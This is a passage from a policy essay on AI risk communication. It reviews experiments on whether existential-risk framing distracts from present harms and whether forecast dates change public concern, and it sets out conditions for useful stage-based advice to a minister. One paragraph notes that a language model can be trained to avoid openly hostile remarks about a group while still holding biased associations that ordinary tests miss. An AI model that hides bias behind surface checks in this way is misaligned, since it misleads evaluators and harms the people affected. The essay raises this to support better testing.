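Some critics worry that talk of superintelligence distracts people from existing problems such as biased hiring software. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 people in the US and the UK, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. Participants saw news headlines that depicted AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits.

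Participants were much more worried about immediate risks than existential ones. According to DIZH, a digital research initiative in Zurich, their concern about current problems stayed high even after dramatic warnings. In a University of Zurich announcement, Hoes concludes that discussing long-term risks does not automatically draw attention away from present ones.

This is good evidence against the simplest version of the worry. But people can be concerned about two problems at once more easily than a parliament can deal with both, because time a committee spends on superintelligence is time it can't spend on hiring software. The experiments also measured reactions to headlines, which may differ from the effect of years of public debate.

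*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) describes a test of messages about AI on 1,063 people. Risks to jobs and children had the greatest potential to mobilise them, while existential risk did worst in every demographic group. A minister who wants public support for an AI law would probably do better to start with a present problem that voters recognise.

Present harms can also go unnoticed because they are hard to measure. Casper and colleagues explain that developers can fairly easily train a language model not to make openly hostile remarks about a group, but the model may still associate that group with worse jobs or character traits, and ordinary tests may miss this. A government could therefore neglect such harms even if it never discussed AGI. Some preparations for later stages would help, because the inspectors and incident reports needed for advanced systems can also reveal problems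 with current ones.

### Do timelines change people's decisions?

The most direct evidence comes from a survey experiment by the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang, summarised in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025). They randomly assigned 2,440 US adults to four groups. Three groups read that experts expected "transformative AI" to cause job losses, with a date of 2026, 2030 or 2060. The fourth, a control group, got no date.

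The survey took place in March 2024, according to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), so the earliest date was less than three years away. The text mentioned jobs from software engineering to nursing. Participants then estimated when machines would take over their own jobs and other people's, rated how worried they were, and said whether they supported policies such as retraining, a universal basic income and limits on automation.

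Shorter timelines generally did not increase either worry about job loss or support for those policies. When Menon and Zhang combined the three groups with dates, they found more concern about technological unemployment than in the control group, but no change in policy preferences. Only the 2060 date significantly raised worry by itself. The researchers suggest that people may have found it more believable than claims of imminent disruption. (The university's news article also describes slightly more anxiety under shorter timelines, but the study's abstract reports no general increase.)

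The experiment suggests that an advocate cannot win public support just by giving an earlier date. It covered only job loss, and people might respond differently to a date for AI that could help someone make a weapon. Each participant also read only one short text. Someone who hears the same date from colleagues and newspapers for a year may take it more seriously.

No published experiment seems to have given policymakers different AI timelines or stage labels and compared their decisions. Existing studies of officials address other questions. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports on surveys from 2022 and 2023 that asked local policymakers what they expected from AI and how they wanted to regulate it. LSE's *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024) describes a 2021 study of how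 US state legislators respond to stories about AI and to expert information. As the title indicates, the study found stories just as important as expert information. This suggests that a vivid account of a future stage could influence a legislator as much as a technical forecast, but the study did not compare different dates.

People with similar forecasts can still want different policies. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, the median economist and the median member of the public both expected substantial AI progress by 2030 and annual growth of about 2.5%. Yet 72% of the economists supported retraining for workers affected by AI but only 14% supported a job guarantee, while the public favoured both. People's values and their beliefs about what works may explain such differences better than the dates they expect.

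A proper test of whether timelines change officials' priorities would be fairly simple. Researchers could give several hundred officials a briefing on AI agents, randomly varying only the expected date and whether it used the word "AGI", and ask each official to divide a fixed budget. Changes in priorities matter more for planning than changes in how worried people feel.

### Conditions for using stages and dates well

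A minister might receive advice from two officials in October 2026. The first predicts AGI in 2029 and asks for an AGI agency by then. The second thinks that sometime between 2028 and 2036, AI may become able to complete a three-month AI research project without human help, which could speed up AI development beyond what current safety testing can handle. Recruiting and training inspectors takes three years, so she wants to hire ten now and review the plan every year.

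The second official's advice is more useful because it meets five conditions:

- It describes an ability that somebody can test. Inspectors could give an AI system research projects and have specialists judge the results, whereas the first official would need the minister to accept a definition of AGI.
- It explains how the ability could cause harm. If the harm depended on adoption as well, the official would also have to estimate how quickly companies would adopt the system.
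- It compares a range of dates with the lead time. The inspectors would be ready in late 2029, too late if the ability arrived in 2028 but in time for most of the range. If it could not arrive before 2045, the minister could wait.
- It limits the cost of a mistake. The minister can stop hiring after any annual review, but a new agency with its own law and headquarters would be much harder to close.
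- It leaves the government free to change what happens. The inspectors' findings could support a decision to slow automated research or to allow it only under certain conditions, and the minister would not have to rely on a company's own announcement.

The fourth condition matters most when the dates are least reliable. If AI never learns to complete such a project, the minister will still have ten trained inspectors who can test the systems that banks and hospitals already use.
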